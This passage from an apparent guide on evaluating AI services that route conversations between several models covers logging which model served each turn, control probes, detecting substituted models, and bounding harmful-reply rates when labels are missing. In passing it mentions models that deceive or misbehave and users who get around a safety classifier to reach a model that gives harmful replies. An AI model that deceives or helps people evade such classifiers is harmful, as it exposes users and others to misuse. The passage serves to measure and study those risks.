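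The reason to test a fixed model is that most scientific claims are about a single model. A tendency to deceive, for example, is a property of a particular model, and an average over two models may not describe either. Comparing two models requires that each set of responses come from only one of them, and nobody can repeat an experiment if the provider has since adjusted the router.

| Claim | Testing the service | Testing a fixed model |
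|---|---|---|
| Users who sent these requests got harmful replies x% of the time | Supports it, for those requests and dates | Supports it only with data on the routing and the other models |
| Model A is more honest than model C | Misleads if another model wrote some replies | Supports it, under the same instructions and settings |
| Someone who gets around the classifier faces little resistance | Misleads unless the testers try to get around it | Supports it, if the model complies when tested without the classifier |
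| The result will hold next month | Misleads if the routing rules change | Supports it while weights and settings stay the same |

In the example with the 0.38% rate, an ordinary user may be fairly safe. But a user who learns to phrase requests so that they stay with A gets a model that misbehaves on 2% of them. Testing the service with ordinary prompts would not reveal this.

A result for a fixed model also may not hold for a service that uses several models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that this model cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In Fable 5.1, the public version, that difference may disappear for the dual-use biology requests its classifier catches, because Fable 5.1 hands those requests to Opus 5.

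Anthropic measured misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the two share an underlying model. This inference is reasonable for the replies that Fable 5 writes. Opus 4.8 writes the others, and Anthropic found its level of misaligned behavior similar too. But testing each model separately doesn't show how one behaves when it continues a conversation the other began. A claim about the service needs tests with the safeguards on. Anthropic's system card includes some, and it states for each test whether it was run on Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

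Evaluators should therefore decide what they want to claim before they choose a test. If they can run both tests, they should use the same prompts for each, because the difference between the results measures the effect of switching between models.

### An evaluation of 200 conversations

Suppose an evaluator plans 200 conversations of ten turns each to measure how often model A gives harmful advice in long conversations. The service can fall back from model A to model B.

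Where possible, the evaluator first fixes the model's dated version, provider, system prompt, temperature and reasoning effort. For KBF, their test with obscure facts, Fang and colleagues collected reference answers through OpenRouter with the provider fixed and fallback disabled. The evaluator also writes the user's messages in advance, because a simulated user would react differently to model A's and model B's replies, and the two conversations would soon diverge.

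Turning fallback off gives the cleanest test of A. A request that the classifier declines is then a separate outcome, neither a safe reply from A nor a failure. But a declined request may end the conversation. If each turn has a 5% chance of triggering the classifier and ending the conversation, only about 120 of the 200 conversations complete all ten turns (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%), and these will tend to be the mildest. This evaluator also wants to know what users get, so they leave fallback on and record when it occurs.

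The log needs to record which model served each turn, not just the router's settings. For Claude, this information is in the usage record. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), a comparison of four routers, describes a service that accepted its routing configuration but sent every request to a default because part of its software was unreachable. Checking the router's actual behavior revealed the fault, which would not have appeared in a log of the settings.

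Reasoning summaries go in a separate field, and the graders score only the replies. A harmful sentence in a summary may be the summarizer's wording, so it should not count against A without other evidence.

#### Control probes

To check without relying on labels, the evaluator also sends test questions before the first turn and after the last. They ask the final questions in a copy of the conversation so that the questions stay out of the history that later turns build on. A mismatch between the two sets of results would show that something had changed, but matching results would not prove that A wrote everything in between.

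If an evaluator sets a test's thresholds using fresh conversations, the test can wrongly flag genuine models in long ones. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) asked nine models for random digits, coin flips and the like, both in fresh conversations and after several turns. A long history changed the genuine models' answers. For example, the local model Gemma 3 27B gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in fresh conversations, but later gave 7 in 77% of cases. With such thresholds, Tian's test wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of long conversations and Gemma in all of them.

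A reference for the final probe must therefore come from A with a similar conversation history. Obscure factual questions are more robust to differences in that history. A reduced version of KBF, with its own decision rule, flagged genuine models in 3% of long conversations and substitutes in 97%. Tian tested it on only two models.

#### Turns of unknown origin

Some labels will be missing because a log entry failed or a relay returned none. A style classifier can fill them in wrongly if the conversation switched models. Tian tested whether such a classifier could tell that a reply was not by the named model. When Haiku 5.5 stood in for Sonnet, the classifier caught 87% of the replies from Haiku's own conversations but only 54% of those Haiku wrote after taking over from Sonnet, because Haiku had picked up Sonnet's style. Across ten pairs of models, a shift towards the earlier model's style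 was still measurable six turns after the switch.

The evaluator should instead mark these turns as unknown and keep them in the results. Suppose the 2,000 replies turn out as follows:

| Served model | Replies | Harmful | Rate | Range allowing for unknown turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 24 | 1.6% | 1.5–1.9% |
| B | 360 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.2–1.6% |
| Unknown | 140 | 5 | 3.6% | |
| Whole service | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | |

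The service's rate doesn't depend on the missing labels. For A, let n be its labelled replies and h the harmful ones among them, and let u and c be the harmful and harmless replies of unknown origin. A's rate is lowest if it wrote all the harmless unknown replies and none of the harmful ones, and highest in the opposite case:

h/(n + c) ≤ rate ≤ (h + u)/(n + u)

This gives 24/1,635 and 29/1,505. B's range is much wider because B has fewer labelled replies.

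In the labelled replies, A is nearly six times as likely as B to give harmful advice. But if B wrote the five harmful unlabelled replies and A wrote the 135 harmless ones, B's rate would be 1.6% and A's 1.5%. With labels missing on 7% of the turns, the evaluator therefore can't tell which model gives harmful advice more often. Dropping the unlabelled turns or assigning them all to A would have hidden this uncertainty.

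Tian's own method, LINEUP, can narrow these ranges. At each turn in question, the evaluator sends the same history to the official A four times, then ranks all five replies, including the service's, by how typical of A they look. If A produced the service's reply, that reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so a single last place is weak evidence of a substitute, and the method combines ranks over several turns. In tests on two closed models and six pairings of a named model with a substitute, it detected 81% of the substitutes after four turns and flagged 5.6% of genuine conversations.

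Suppose the 140 unknown turns come from 35 conversations, with four turns in each. The method should flag about two conversations if A wrote them all, and about 28 if substitutes like Tian's wrote them all. The evaluator would learn roughly how many conversations came from A and how many from substitutes, but could still be wrong about any one conversation.

The comparison replies have to come from the same time as the originals. In an earlier run with a gap of two to four days, Tian's method rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. The evaluator therefore has to collect the comparison replies as the conversations run, before knowing which labels will be missing. Collecting them for four turns in each of the 200 conversations would cost about $90 at Tian's price for Sonnet.

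#### Reporting the results

The ranges in the table cover only the missing labels, and chance adds more uncertainty. If replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 replies carry about as much information as 1,050 independent ones (2,000 ÷ 1.9). To estimate the uncertainty from chance, the evaluator can repeatedly draw whole conversations at random, allowing repeats, and see how much the rates vary between draws. Li and colleagues did this when they tested replacements of single replies, and they recorded failed requests as missing data rather than wrong answers.

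The rates by model still don't compare A and B fairly, because the two models answered different messages. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, handled a similar problem well. It separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part, and compared Fable with other models on the first group as well as overall. On the first group, Fable passed 22.8% of tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. For Fable, the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that involved a switch and 22.0% overall.

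Those figures imply that about 15% of tasks involved a switch, while *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused about 35%, so the two figures must measure different things. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only a blended score for Fable, with Opus answering about 8% of the tasks, so nobody can work out Fable's own result from that score.

To compare A and B fairly in the worked example, the evaluator has to run the same 200 scripts with each model alone, from the first turn. This also shows whether A's earlier replies contributed to B's low rate in the mixed conversations. Before a provider changes its routing, Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the model that would take over. They also advise monitoring the first turns after a switch, so the report should list those turns separately.

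An evaluator who also tests consistency should first count only pairs of turns by the same model. If model A writes the first six of ten turns and model B writes the last four, 24 of the 45 possible pairs compare A with B. The evaluator can report those pairs separately as a measure of the service's consistency, since users do encounter such contradictions. The assistant's explanation of why it said something counts as a self-report only if the log lists the same model for both the statement and the explanation.
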